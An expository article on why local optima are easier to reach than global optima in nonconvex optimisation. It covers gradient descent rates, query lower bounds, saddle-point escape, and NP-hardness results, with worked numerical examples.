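# Local and global optima in nonconvex optimisation: why they differ in difficulty, and where the difference matters for learning systems

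## Local and global optima, and how their difficulty is measured

In mathematical optimisation, a local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, and a global optimum is one that no change of any size can improve. Every global optimum is therefore also a local one. In convex problems, where the function to minimise is shaped like a bowl, every local optimum is also global. In nonconvex problems, a local optimum can fall short of the global one, just as someone who walks downhill from a random spot in the mountains usually ends up in a valley that isn't the lowest. Training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, and the standard training methods similarly take small steps downhill from wherever they start.

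How much harder it is to find a global optimum than a local one depends on the definition of "local" and the measure of work. Researchers use several of each, and results that seem to contradict each other often just use different ones.

### Basic definitions

The *objective* is the function f to minimise, such as a cost or a prediction error. Its input x is a list of d real numbers, where d is the dimension of the problem. Maximising a utility u is the same as minimising −u, so we only need to discuss minimisation. Any constraints confine x to a *feasible set* D.

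The *gradient* ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of f at x, one for each coordinate. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the slope in that direction. The *Hessian* ∇²f(x) is the d × d table of second derivatives. The curvature of f along a unit vector v is vᵀ∇²f(x)v, which is positive where f bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. In one dimension, the gradient and the Hessian are f′ and f″.

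A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above a chord, meaning a straight segment between two points of the graph. In symbols, for all x and y and every γ between 0 and 1,

f((1 − γ)x + γy) ≤ (1 − γ)f(x) + γf(y).

Chewi (2026) proves in *Lectures on Optimization* that a twice-differentiable function on the whole space is convex exactly when it has no negative curvature at any point in any direction. A minimisation problem is *nonconvex* if its objective lies somewhere above a chord between two points on its graph. Throughout this section, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

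A *stationary point* is a point where the gradient is zero. It can be a local minimum, a local maximum or a *saddle point*, from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. The function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, with curvature 2 along the x-axis and −2 along the y-axis.

With constraints, the best point may sit on the boundary of D, where the gradient need not vanish. Minimise f(x) = x over the interval from 0 to 1, and the answer is x = 0, although the slope there is 1. The counterpart of a stationary point is then a *KKT point*, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker: a feasible point at which no feasible direction gives a first-order improvement. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, give the formal version. If the constraints read gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, then x is a KKT point when it is feasible and there are multipliers μᵢ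 ≥ 0 with

∇f(x) + μ₁∇g₁(x) + … + μₘ∇gₘ(x) = 0,

where μᵢ may be positive only if the i-th constraint is tight, that is, gᵢ(x) = 0. In the example the constraint is −x ≤ 0 and the multiplier is 1. When all constraints are linear, every local minimum is a KKT point. Curved constraints need some extra regularity conditions for that.

A feasible point x is a *local optimum* (here, a local minimum) of f if there is a radius r > 0, which may be arbitrarily small, such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for every feasible y within distance r of x. It is a *global optimum* if f(x) ≤ f(y) for every feasible y.

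### Why local implies global under convexity

Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) has a two-line proof. Let x be a local minimum of a convex function and y any other feasible point. Move a small fraction γ of the way from x towards y. For γ small enough the new point is still inside the neighbourhood where x is best, so

f(x) ≤ f((1 − γ)x + γy) ≤ (1 − γ)f(x) + γf(y).

Subtracting (1 − γ)f(x) from both ends and dividing by γ gives f(x) ≤ f(y). Since y was arbitrary, x is a global minimum.

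The left inequality only restates that x is a local minimum, so it holds for any function. The right inequality is the chord condition, which relates the value right next to x to the value at y, however far away y is. Without convexity, the right inequality can fail.

### A function with two valleys

The function f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x is not convex, because its second derivative, 12x² − 4, is negative whenever |x| is below about 0.577. Its first derivative, 4x³ − 4x + 0.3, is zero at three points. Two are minima, one near x = −1.035 with a value of about −1.31 and one near x = 0.960 with a value of about −0.71. The third, near x = 0.075, is a local maximum.

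With x = 0.960, y = −1.035 and γ = 0.01 in the proof, the point one hundredth of the way from x to y is about 0.940, where f is about −0.704. This is above f(0.960) ≈ −0.706, so the left inequality holds. The right inequality fails because the chord's height there is −0.712, which is below −0.704.

*Gradient descent* repeatedly steps against the gradient: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ηf′(xₖ). Suppose the step size η is fixed at 0.04 and the start lies between −1.5 and 1.5. On that interval f″ is at most 23, so the map x ↦ x − 0.04f′(x) is increasing. It therefore keeps points in order, and no step can jump over a stationary point. As a result, the maximum near 0.075 separates the starting points that lead to one minimum from those that lead to the other. At 0.07 the slope is slightly positive, so iterates starting there move left and settle near −1.035. At 0.08 the slope is slightly negative, so they move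 right and settle near 0.960. Moving the start by 0.01 changes the final value of f by 0.6.

An algorithm that has reached the minimum near x = 0.960 cannot determine from nearby measurements whether a better one exists. Let g be a second function that equals f for x ≥ 0.6 and follows the tangent to f at 0.6, which has slope −1.236, for x < 0.6. This g is convex, and its global minimum is the point near 0.960. To the right of 0.6, f and g have the same values and the same derivatives of every order. Measurements taken only there are therefore identical for both functions, even though the point is only a local minimum of f.

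Someone who knows in advance that the function is a polynomial of degree four can still find the other minimum. Five exact values, taken anywhere, even all close to 0.960, are enough to recover all the coefficients and then calculate where that minimum is. The difficulty of the problem therefore depends on what information the algorithm has, so the theory measures difficulty in two ways.

### Counting queries and counting running time

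Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the optimisation theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, point out that the question "how many operations does it take to minimise f?" has no answer as it stands. If f(x) = ‖x − a‖², a program that prints a whatever its input finds the minimum with zero operations, but it is useless for functions with a different minimiser. Theorists therefore fix a class of functions, require one algorithm to succeed on all of them, and measure its *worst case*, the most operations it needs on any function in the class.

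In the *oracle model*, or black-box model, which Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin developed in the 1970s, an algorithm learns about f only by querying points. Each query returns the value of f at that point, perhaps along with the gradient or the Hessian. Only the number of queries counts, however much the algorithm computes between them. Nemirovski's lecture notes, *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (1994), also require the oracle to be local, meaning that its answer at x depends only on how f behaves in a neighbourhood of x. This is the property that made f and g indistinguishable.

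Queries are informative only if the class excludes functions that change arbitrarily fast, since otherwise a dip of any depth could hide between two neighbouring query points. Two assumptions recur:

- f is *L-Lipschitz* if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so its slope never exceeds L.
- f is *L-smooth* if ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, so its slope changes at a rate of at most L.

The quartic is Lipschitz with constant 7.8 and smooth with constant 23 on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, but it is neither Lipschitz nor smooth on the whole line.

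In the *explicit model*, or white-box model, the algorithm receives a complete description of f, and difficulty is measured by running time as a function of the description's length in bits. The description might be a polynomial's coefficients, or a circuit or program that computes f and ∇f. The quartic's coefficients, 1, −2 and 0.3, are enough to find its local and global minima by solving the cubic equation f′(x) = 0 and comparing the values of f at the three roots.

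Lower bounds in the oracle model are unconditional because they follow from the limited information available to the algorithm, but they apply only to algorithms that access f solely through queries. Gasnikov and colleagues recount how this restriction came to matter in convex optimisation, where interior-point methods, which use the internal structure of a problem, generally outperformed black-box methods that theorists had proved optimal. The proofs were still correct, since they covered only methods confined to the oracle. Hardness results in the explicit model apply to every algorithm, but they depend on unproved conjectures, usually that P differs from NP.

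*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Nemirovski illustrates the two with a graph and two marked vertices. Deciding whether a path joins the vertices is in P. Deciding whether a path joins them and visits every other vertex exactly once is in NP, because a proposed path is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, which would make P equal to NP. Computing the global minimum of f on D also answers a yes-or-no question, whether f takes a value of t or lower anywhere on D. If that question is NP-hard, so is the minimisation.

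All of this concerns worst cases, which can be a poor guide to the inputs people actually have. Nemirovski's example is the simplex method for linear programming. Victor Klee and George Minty found a family of problems, with n variables and 2n constraints, on which one version of the method takes 2ⁿ steps, yet the method remained extremely efficient in practice. A slow worst case for one algorithm also doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different algorithm solves linear programs in polynomial time.

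### Accuracy and its digits

Algorithms for continuous problems rarely return exact answers, so each goal comes with a *tolerance* ε > 0. An approximate global optimum has a value within ε of the best value. An *approximate stationary point* has a gradient of length at most ε, which does not guarantee a value near the best. For example, the quartic's gradient is zero at the worse minimum, where the value is 0.6 too high.

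The number of queries an algorithm needs to reach accuracy ε can grow with 1/ε or with the number of digits of accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, 1/ε is ten billion, while the number of digits is ten. Nemirovski shows that bisection minimises a convex function on an interval, with values between 0 and V, using about log₂(V/ε) queries. With V = 1, ten digits take 34 queries, and each further digit takes three or four more. An algorithm whose query count grows like 1/ε needs ten billion queries for ten digits and ten times as many for eleven.

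Adding a single dimension can move a problem from one regime to the other. In *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) consider smooth, bounded, possibly nonconvex functions without constraints. In one dimension, about log(1/ε) queries are enough to find an approximate stationary point. They prove that in two dimensions it takes on the order of 1/ε queries.

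For two or three digits of accuracy, it hardly matters whether an algorithm's running time grows with 1/ε or with the number of digits, because both are practical. In the explicit model, where the tolerance ε is part of the input, the difference can decide whether a problem counts as easy. Writing 10⁻¹⁰ in binary takes only about 34 bits, so a running time proportional to 1/ε is exponential in the input length. *Polynomial time* in the strict sense, as in *Advances in convex optimization*, therefore means polynomial in the size of the instance and the number of accuracy digits. Fearnley and colleagues show that finding an approximate KKT point on the cube [0,1]ⁿ takes polynomial time if ε and the Lipschitz constant L are given in unary, a notation as long as the number itself (1/ε for the tolerance). In binary, the problem is tractable if the objective is convex, but in general it is very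 probably intractable even on a square. For nonconvex objectives, the claim that approximate stationary points are easy to find therefore applies only at modest accuracy.

### The ladder of goals

*Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) describes settling for a stationary point or a local minimum as a common response to the hardness of global optimisation. It is useful to distinguish between these two goals.

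| Goal | Requirement | Where the quartic meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate stationary point | gradient of length at most ε | short intervals around −1.035, 0.075 and 0.960 (for ε = 0.02) |
| Exact stationary point, or KKT point under constraints | no first-order improvement | near −1.035, 0.075 and 0.960 |
| Local optimum | no better point within some small radius | near −1.035 and 0.960 |
| Global optimum | no better point anywhere | near −1.035 |

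For a differentiable objective without constraints, each goal in the table implies those above it. Under linear constraints, the same holds if an approximate KKT point replaces the approximate stationary point in the first row. An approximate KKT point is a feasible point at which the sum in the KKT condition has length at most ε rather than exactly zero. None of the implications reverses. The gradient of eˣ becomes arbitrarily small as x decreases, but the function has no stationary point. The quartic has a stationary point near 0.075 that is a maximum. The first goal is so weak that gradient descent starting at 0.08, and set to stop once the slope is at most 0.02 in size, stops before its first step, very close to this maximum.

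If a function is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum. A convex function also lies on or above all its tangents, so if the gradient at x has length at most ε and a global minimum lies at distance R from x, then f(x) exceeds the minimum value by at most εR. A small gradient therefore guarantees a nearly optimal value, provided R is not huge.

Without convexity, a stationary point need not be a local minimum, and second derivatives settle only some cases. If the curvature at a stationary point is positive in every direction, the point is a local minimum, and if it is negative in some direction, the point is not. The test is inconclusive when the curvature is zero in some direction and negative in none. For example, x³ and x⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, but only x⁴ has a local minimum there. With many variables, such cases can be hard to decide. Telling whether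 a given point is a local minimum of a degree-four polynomial is NP-hard, whereas checking that it is stationary only requires evaluating the gradient.

Goals higher on the ladder demand more, but they are not always harder to reach. Every local minimum is a stationary point, so finding a local minimum is the more demanding goal. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, found that it can nevertheless be easier for polynomials of degree three. Deciding whether such a polynomial has any stationary point is NP-hard. But a local minimum, if there is one, can be found without solving that problem first, through a modest number of semidefinite programs, a tractable kind of convex problem.

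## What gradient descent can reach at modest cost

An approximate stationary point is the weakest goal considered here. Gradient descent reaches one on every smooth function that is bounded below, from any starting point. The proof takes a few lines and also bounds the number of steps.

### The basic guarantee

Suppose f is L-smooth, so its gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and write g for the gradient at the current point x. Gradient descent moves from x to x − ηg. At the start of this move, f falls at a rate of ‖g‖² per unit of step size. By the time the step size has grown to s, the point has moved a distance of s‖g‖ and the gradient has changed by at most Ls‖g‖, so f still falls at a rate of at least (1 − Ls)‖g‖². Adding up these rates from s = 0 to s = η gives

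f(x) − f(x − ηg) ≥ η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖².

The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where each step lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). This bound is exact for the function Lx²/2, as He and Jiang (2026) note in *Gradient Descent Achieves O(ε^(−7/4)) Convergence*. On that function, any step size above 2/L increases the function's value.

Let Δ be the difference between the value of f at the starting point and its lowest value. As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step with η = 1/L lowers f by more than ε²/(2L). Since f cannot fall by more than Δ in total, gradient descent finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε within 2LΔ/ε² steps.

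With L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, each step lowers f by at least five millionths until the gradient norm falls to ε, so 200,000 steps are enough. A tolerance of 0.001 raises the bound to 20 million steps, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ raises it to 2 × 10²¹, far too many to run.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound, so 200,000 steps are enough for two variables or a billion, provided L and Δ are the same. Each step takes more computation with a billion variables, because the gradient has a billion entries. L and Δ can also grow with the dimension. For example, if f is a sum of d copies of a one-variable function, one copy per coordinate, L stays the same but Δ and the bound are both d times as large.

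The bound is often very loose. For the quartic x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x, with a start at x = 0.5, a step size of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.02, the bound is about 118,000 steps. Gradient descent takes 20 and stops at x ≈ 0.957, in the valley of the worse minimum.

The proof depends on smoothness. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so even points right next to the minimum fail the gradient test. For functions with such kinks, theorists use a weaker goal called Goldstein stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ of the point to have length at most ε. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) puts the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach this goal on the order of ΔL²/(δε³), where L is now a bound on the slope of f itself.

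### Why no algorithm beats 1/ε² on all smooth functions

Gradient descent is optimal, up to a constant factor, for finding stationary points of L-smooth functions. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, proved that for every algorithm there is an L-smooth function on which it needs on the order of LΔ/ε² queries to find an ε-stationary point. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices and each query returns all derivatives of f.

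The proof uses hard functions whose coordinates form an ordered chain. At a point where only the first i − 1 coordinates are nonzero, the gradient reveals at most the first i coordinates. An algorithm that starts at the origin and moves only along coordinates it has already seen therefore uncovers at most one new coordinate per query, and the gradient norm stays above ε until it reaches the end of the chain. To prevent other algorithms from guessing later coordinates, the proof rotates the chain into directions they cannot anticipate.

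Parallel computing does not overcome this obstacle when the dimension d is high. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* shows that an algorithm can make polynomially many queries in d per round and still have no better rate than gradient descent, which makes one query per round.

But a long chain needs many dimensions. The construction of Carmon and colleagues uses 2T + 1 dimensions to force a deterministic algorithm to make T queries, and on the order of T² log T to force a randomised one. Faster methods exist in low dimension, where the type of query also matters. The log(1/ε) rate in one dimension relies on function values as well as gradients. If queries return only gradients, deterministic algorithms need about 1/ε² queries and randomised ones about 1/ε. Sinho Chewi, Sébastien Bubeck and Adil Salim, who proved these one-dimensional results, conjectured that randomness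 stops helping in two dimensions. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) refutes this with a randomised algorithm that needs only about ε^(−4/3) gradients in two dimensions.

### Smoother functions

In high dimension, an algorithm can improve on 1/ε² steps only for a narrower class of functions. If the functions are convex, an accelerated version of gradient descent needs only about (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps, as Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) note in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*. Without convexity, the usual extra assumption is that the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning that the curvature in any direction changes at a rate of at most a constant ρ. Algorithms that use only function values and gradients can then reach the goal in about ε^(−7/4) steps.

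One such algorithm, by Yair Carmon and co-authors, runs a fast method designed for convex functions and checks whether f behaves as if it were convex. If f does, the algorithm benefits from the method's speed. If not, it uses the failed check to find a way to lower f.

He and Jiang showed that plain gradient descent can achieve the same rate if its step sizes are changed. They developed the result with OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 and verified it in the proof-checking language Lean. A single step longer than 2/L can raise f, but a suitable sequence of long and short steps still lowers it overall. One of their sequences has six steps, of sizes 1, 2, 1.17, 1, 6.83 and 1 in units of 1/L, which add up to 13 instead of the standard 6. On a quadratic function, the guaranteed decrease grows in the same proportion. On other functions the curvature changes between steps, so the algorithm shortens steps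 that would carry it too far. The sequences can be longer when ε is smaller, and the average progress per step grows like ε^(−1/4). This reduces the number of steps needed from order ε^(−2) to order ε^(−7/4).

For several years nobody knew whether ε^(−7/4) was the limit, because the 2017 lower bound was slightly smaller, at ε^(−12/7). *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) closed the gap for deterministic algorithms, using a construction found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the bound to randomised algorithms, and an automated research system did nearly all of the work.

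The proof by Zhang and colleagues also shows where the exponent comes from. Their hard function has about ε^(−3/2) stages, each containing a quadratic problem that takes about ε^(−1/4) queries to solve. An essential part of each problem stays hidden until the algorithm has solved the previous one, so the algorithm must solve them in order, which takes about ε^(−7/4) queries in total.

A Lipschitz third derivative improves the rate to ε^(−5/3), but Zhou also proved that, for algorithms that query only gradients, assumptions about the fourth and higher derivatives do not improve the exponent further. Algorithms that can also query higher derivatives keep improving as more smoothness is assumed. The table compares the two kinds of algorithm in high dimension. The numbers in brackets are for ε = 0.01 and leave out constants and logarithms.

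| Highest Lipschitz derivative | Queries return values and gradients | Queries also return derivatives up to that order |
|---|---|---|
| First (gradient) | ε^(−2) (10,000) | ε^(−2) (10,000) |
| Second (Hessian) | ε^(−7/4) (3,200) | ε^(−3/2) (1,000) |
| Third | ε^(−5/3) (2,200) | ε^(−4/3) (460) |
| Fourth | ε^(−5/3) (2,200) | ε^(−5/4) (320) |

The right-hand column counts queries, not computing time. A Hessian in d variables has d² entries, so with a million variables it has a trillion, and one Hessian query can take more computing time than all the gradient steps it saves. The gains in the middle column are small at ordinary accuracy. At ε = 0.01, the better exponent for a Lipschitz Hessian saves a factor of about three.

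### Noisy gradients

People who train neural networks rarely compute exact gradients. At each step they estimate the gradient from a random sample of the data, a method called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). If the estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance, SGD finds an approximate stationary point after about ε^(−4) estimates. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) proves that no algorithm has a better rate on smooth functions in general.

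When the true gradient has a length of about ε, an algorithm must average about 1/ε² noisy estimates to distinguish it from the noise. It needs about 1/ε² such steps, so the total is roughly ε^(−4) estimates. Ignoring constants, this is 100 million estimates for ε = 0.01, compared with 10,000 exact gradients. The rate improves to ε^(−3) if the noisy estimates themselves change smoothly with x on average.

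### Saddle points

All these bounds allow an algorithm to stop at a saddle point, or even at a local maximum. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates what happens near a saddle with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² and a step size of 1/4. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 3/2. Gradient descent converges to the saddle point at the origin if it starts exactly on the line x₂ = 0. If it starts at x₂ = 10⁻⁶ instead, x₂ exceeds 1 after 35 steps and the iterates move away from the saddle.

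A line has zero area, so a random starting point almost surely misses it. Jason Lee and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2016. A saddle point is called *strict* if the curvature there is negative in some direction. Their result assumes that f is L-smooth with a continuous Hessian, that the step size is below 1/L, and that the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Under these conditions, if gradient descent converges, then with probability one its limit is a stationary point without negative curvature, and so not a strict saddle.

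The theorem does not cover saddles that are not strict. The function f(x) = x³ has one at x = 0, where its slope and curvature are both zero. With small steps, gradient descent from any small positive start converges slowly to 0, although f is lower at every negative x. These starting points fill an interval, so a random start can easily land in it.

The theorem also gives no bound on the number of steps. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent passes d saddle points in turn before it reaches a local minimum. Gradient descent started at a random point in a cube almost surely stays far from every local minimum of this function for a number of steps exponential in d.

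Each saddle takes longer to escape than the one before, because the coordinates that lead away from later saddles shrink while gradient descent is escaping earlier ones. Suppose for simplicity that each coordinate halves at every step until gradient descent reaches its saddle, and then grows by a factor of 3/2 per step. If the first saddle takes 10 steps to escape, the next coordinate shrinks about a thousandfold in that time and needs 17 steps to recover. The third saddle takes about 46 steps, the fourth about 125 and the twentieth about a billion.

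Small random perturbations remove this delay. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed the following algorithm:

1. Run ordinary gradient descent while the gradient is large.
2. When the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation, move to a random point in a tiny ball around the current one.
3. Continue with gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. If f has not fallen by a set amount by then, return the point from before the perturbation.

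Perturbed gradient descent works because the points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form a thin band. A random point in the ball around the current point is very unlikely to lie in that band, even if the current point does. On the function with d saddles, the algorithm spends about the same time at each saddle and finishes in polynomial time.

In general, the algorithm needs on the order of (LΔ/ε²) log⁴(dLΔ/(ε²δ)) steps, where δ is the probability of failure. The dimension d appears only inside the logarithm, so with L = 10, Δ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, going from a thousand variables to a million multiplies the bound by less than three. But the log⁴ factor is about 800,000 for a million variables, so the guarantee is far weaker in absolute terms than the 1/ε² rate suggests. For SGD with perturbations, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a rate of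 ε^(−4), up to logarithmic factors, if the noisy gradients are Lipschitz. In both settings, the bounds for avoiding strict saddles are larger than those for finding a small gradient only by logarithmic factors.

### Second-order stationary points

The perturbed algorithm finds an *approximate second-order stationary point*. For a function whose Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ, this is a point x with

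‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and vᵀ∇²f(x)v ≥ −√(ρε) for every unit vector v.

The gradient must be small, and no direction may have strongly negative curvature. The quartic's local maximum near 0.075 meets the first condition but not the second. Its curvature is about −3.9, which is below the minimum of −0.85 allowed for a tolerance of ε = 0.02 on the interval from −1.5 to 1.5, where ρ = 36.

Such a point may not be a local minimum, because the second condition allows some negative curvature. The amount allowed shrinks only with the square root of ε. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a local maximum with curvature −0.01 in every direction still qualifies. Setting ε to zero does not solve the problem, because second derivatives alone cannot show whether a point is a local minimum in cases such as x³ at the origin.

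Jin and colleagues assume that all saddle points, which they define to include local maxima, are strict. The second-order stationary points are then exactly the local minima. For approximate second-order stationary points, they need a stronger assumption, that every point with a small gradient either has clearly negative curvature in some direction or lies close to a local minimum. Without such assumptions, finding a true local minimum can be intractable.

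### Distance from the global value

None of these guarantees gives a useful bound on how far the final value lies above the global minimum. Plain gradient descent with step size 1/L never raises f, so it ends at most Δ above the lowest value, but the starting point already met that bound. It may make no progress at all, for example if it starts at the quartic's worse minimum. On some problems every second-order stationary point is close to a global minimum, but that has to be proved separately.

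A point with a small gradient can have a value far above the minimum, even when f has no other local minimum. Carmon and colleagues describe the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function, whose only stationary point is its global minimum. Florian Jarre showed that algorithms that choose their step size by line search take exponentially many steps to get close to this minimum. They can still find a small gradient quickly, because the function has points where the gradient is at most ε but the value exceeds the minimum by much more than ε. An algorithm guaranteed to come within ε of the minimum value on every smooth function would need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension.

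## Why a global optimum is hard to find

A gradient describes a function only near one point, whereas a global optimum depends on the whole feasible set. In the oracle model, where an algorithm learns about the function only by querying it at chosen points, the number of queries needed to find a global optimum grows exponentially with the number of variables. An algorithm given a full description of the objective needs no queries, but finding a global optimum is still NP-hard, even for nonconvex quadratic functions.

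### A dip that queries miss

Let f be a function on the unit cube [0,1]ⁿ with Lipschitz constant M, meaning here that f changes by at most Mr if no coordinate changes by more than r. The goal is to find a point where f is less than ε above its minimum. Danilova and colleagues present the classical argument that this can take a huge number of queries.

We can divide the cube into (M/2ε)ⁿ cells with sides of length 2ε/M. We can then define f to be zero everywhere except in one cell, where it dips from zero at the boundary to −ε at the centre. A query in any other cell returns a value and gradient of zero, which rules out only that cell. In the worst case, an algorithm checks the cell with the dip last, after about (M/2ε)ⁿ queries.

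With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, the cells have sides of 0.1, so there are 10ⁿ of them. That is a hundred cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. At a billion queries per second, checking every cell takes ten seconds in ten dimensions and over 3,000 years in twenty.

The bound is essentially exact. Every point of the cube lies within ε/M of the centre of some cell, so an algorithm that queries all the centres finds a value at most ε above the minimum.

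Choosing queries at random barely helps. If the dip is in a cell chosen at random, an algorithm that has checked half the cells has about an even chance of having found it. In ten dimensions, checking half the cells still takes five billion queries.

Smoothness reduces the work further, but it still grows exponentially with the dimension n. If f must be L-smooth, a dip of depth ε must have rounded edges and a radius on the order of √(ε/L). Fewer dips then fit into the cube, on the order of (L/ε)^(n/2), up to a constant raised to the power n. Bounding the p-th derivative instead changes the exponent to n/p, which is still proportional to n.

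A similar bound applies to stationary points if the search has to stay inside a box. Danilova and colleagues cite a result that, for functions with a Lipschitz Hessian and a stationary point somewhere in the box, finding a point in the box with a small gradient takes a number of queries exponential in n. This is consistent with the 2LΔ/ε² steps that gradient descent needs in any dimension, because ordinary gradient descent can leave the box.

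All these searches rely on a known limit to how fast f can change. Without one, no finite number of queries guarantees a nearly optimal value. *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model* (Lakshmanan, 2024) proves this for functions known only to be continuous, even if queries also return gradients and Hessians. The best value found on an ever finer grid does approach the minimum, but there is no way to tell when it is close enough to stop.

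### Cliques inside a quadratic function

A polynomial cannot have a hidden dip of this kind, because a polynomial that is constant in one region is constant everywhere. As with the one-variable quartic, enough exact values determine it completely. For degree four in ten variables, 1,001 well-chosen queries are enough. Computing the minimum can still be intractable, even for degree two, and a theorem about graphs shows why.

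A *graph* consists of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A *clique* is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and ω(G) is the number of vertices in the largest clique of the graph G. The *adjacency matrix* A has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertices i and j, and a 0 otherwise. Now place a weight xᵢ ≥ 0 on each vertex so that the weights add up to 1. The set of all such x is called the *simplex*. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published the following result in 1965, as *On generalized KKT points for the Motzkin-Straus program* (2023) recounts:

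the maximum of xᵀAx over the simplex is 1 − 1/ω(G).

Spreading the weight evenly over a clique of k vertices gives a value of 1 − 1/k, so the maximum is at least 1 − 1/ω(G). To see that it is no larger, suppose two vertices carry weight but no edge joins them. The value xᵀAx changes linearly as weight moves from one to the other, so we can move all their weight onto one of them without lowering it. Repeating this leaves weight only on a clique, where xᵀAx equals 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. This value is largest when the weights are equal.

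Take a graph with five vertices, in which vertices 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and a separate edge joins vertices 4 and 5. Then

xᵀAx = 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₄x₅).

A weight of 1/3 on each corner of the triangle gives the global maximum, 2/3. A weight of 1/2 on each of vertices 4 and 5 gives 1/2, which is a strict local maximum. If a total weight of t moves from the edge to the triangle, the value is at most (1 − t)²/2 + 2t²/3, or 1/2 − t + 7t²/6. This is below 1/2 for every t between 0 and 6/7. An algorithm that starts at the edge and takes only small steps that increase the value therefore never reaches the triangle.

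The clique number ω(G) follows directly from the global maximum, and computing ω(G) is NP-hard. Global quadratic optimisation is therefore NP-hard too, even over a set as simple as the simplex.

*Solving the Maximum Clique Problem with Symmetric Rank-One Nonnegative Matrix Approximation* (2015) notes that if the diagonal entries of A are 1/2 instead of 0, every local maximum corresponds to a *maximal* clique, which no further vertex can join, and every global maximum to a largest clique. A local maximum is then easy to find, because a maximal clique can be built by going through the vertices once and keeping each one that is joined to all those already kept. Finding a largest clique in polynomial time is impossible unless P = NP, so a global maximum is hard to find. For some other quadratic problems, even a local optimum is hard to find.

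### How little nonconvexity is enough

The difficulty does not depend on constraints. Danilova and colleagues give an unconstrained example of degree four, built from whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ:

f(x) = Σxᵢ⁴ − (Σxᵢ²)²/n + (Σaᵢxᵢ)⁴ + (1 − x₁)⁴.

The first two terms together are never negative, and they cancel only if all the xᵢ have the same absolute value. The last term is zero only if x₁ = 1. So f reaches zero exactly when each xᵢ can be set to 1 or −1 so that Σaᵢxᵢ = 0, which means splitting the numbers aᵢ into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 3, 1 and 2 can be split this way, since 3 = 1 + 2, and f is zero at (1, −1, −1). For 3, 1 and 1, the minimum is positive because no such split exists. Deciding whether a split exists is NP-hard, so deciding whether the minimum of f is zero is NP-hard too.

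A problem can be hard even if its objective has few directions of negative curvature. One example is minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints. The function's curvature is the same at every point, and the eigenvalues of its Hessian are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. If none is negative, the problem is convex and can be solved in polynomial time. In 1991 Panos Pardalos and Stephen Vavasis proved that one negative eigenvalue is enough to make it NP-hard. Let t be the coordinate along the direction of negative curvature. For any fixed t, finding the best values of the other variables is a convex problem, so only a search over t remains. That search can be hard because the lowest objective value for each t, as a function of t, can have exponentially many local minima.

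### When a nearly optimal value is good enough

For some problems, a nearly optimal value is as hard to find as an optimal one. In the Motzkin–Straus problem, cliques of k and k + 1 vertices give values that differ by 1/(k(k + 1)), which is more than 1/n², so a value within 1/n² of the maximum still determines ω(G). The problem is therefore NP-hard even when the allowed error ε is 1/n². This is a much stronger obstacle than the one for approximate KKT points on the cube, which become tractable if the running time may grow polynomially with 1/ε.

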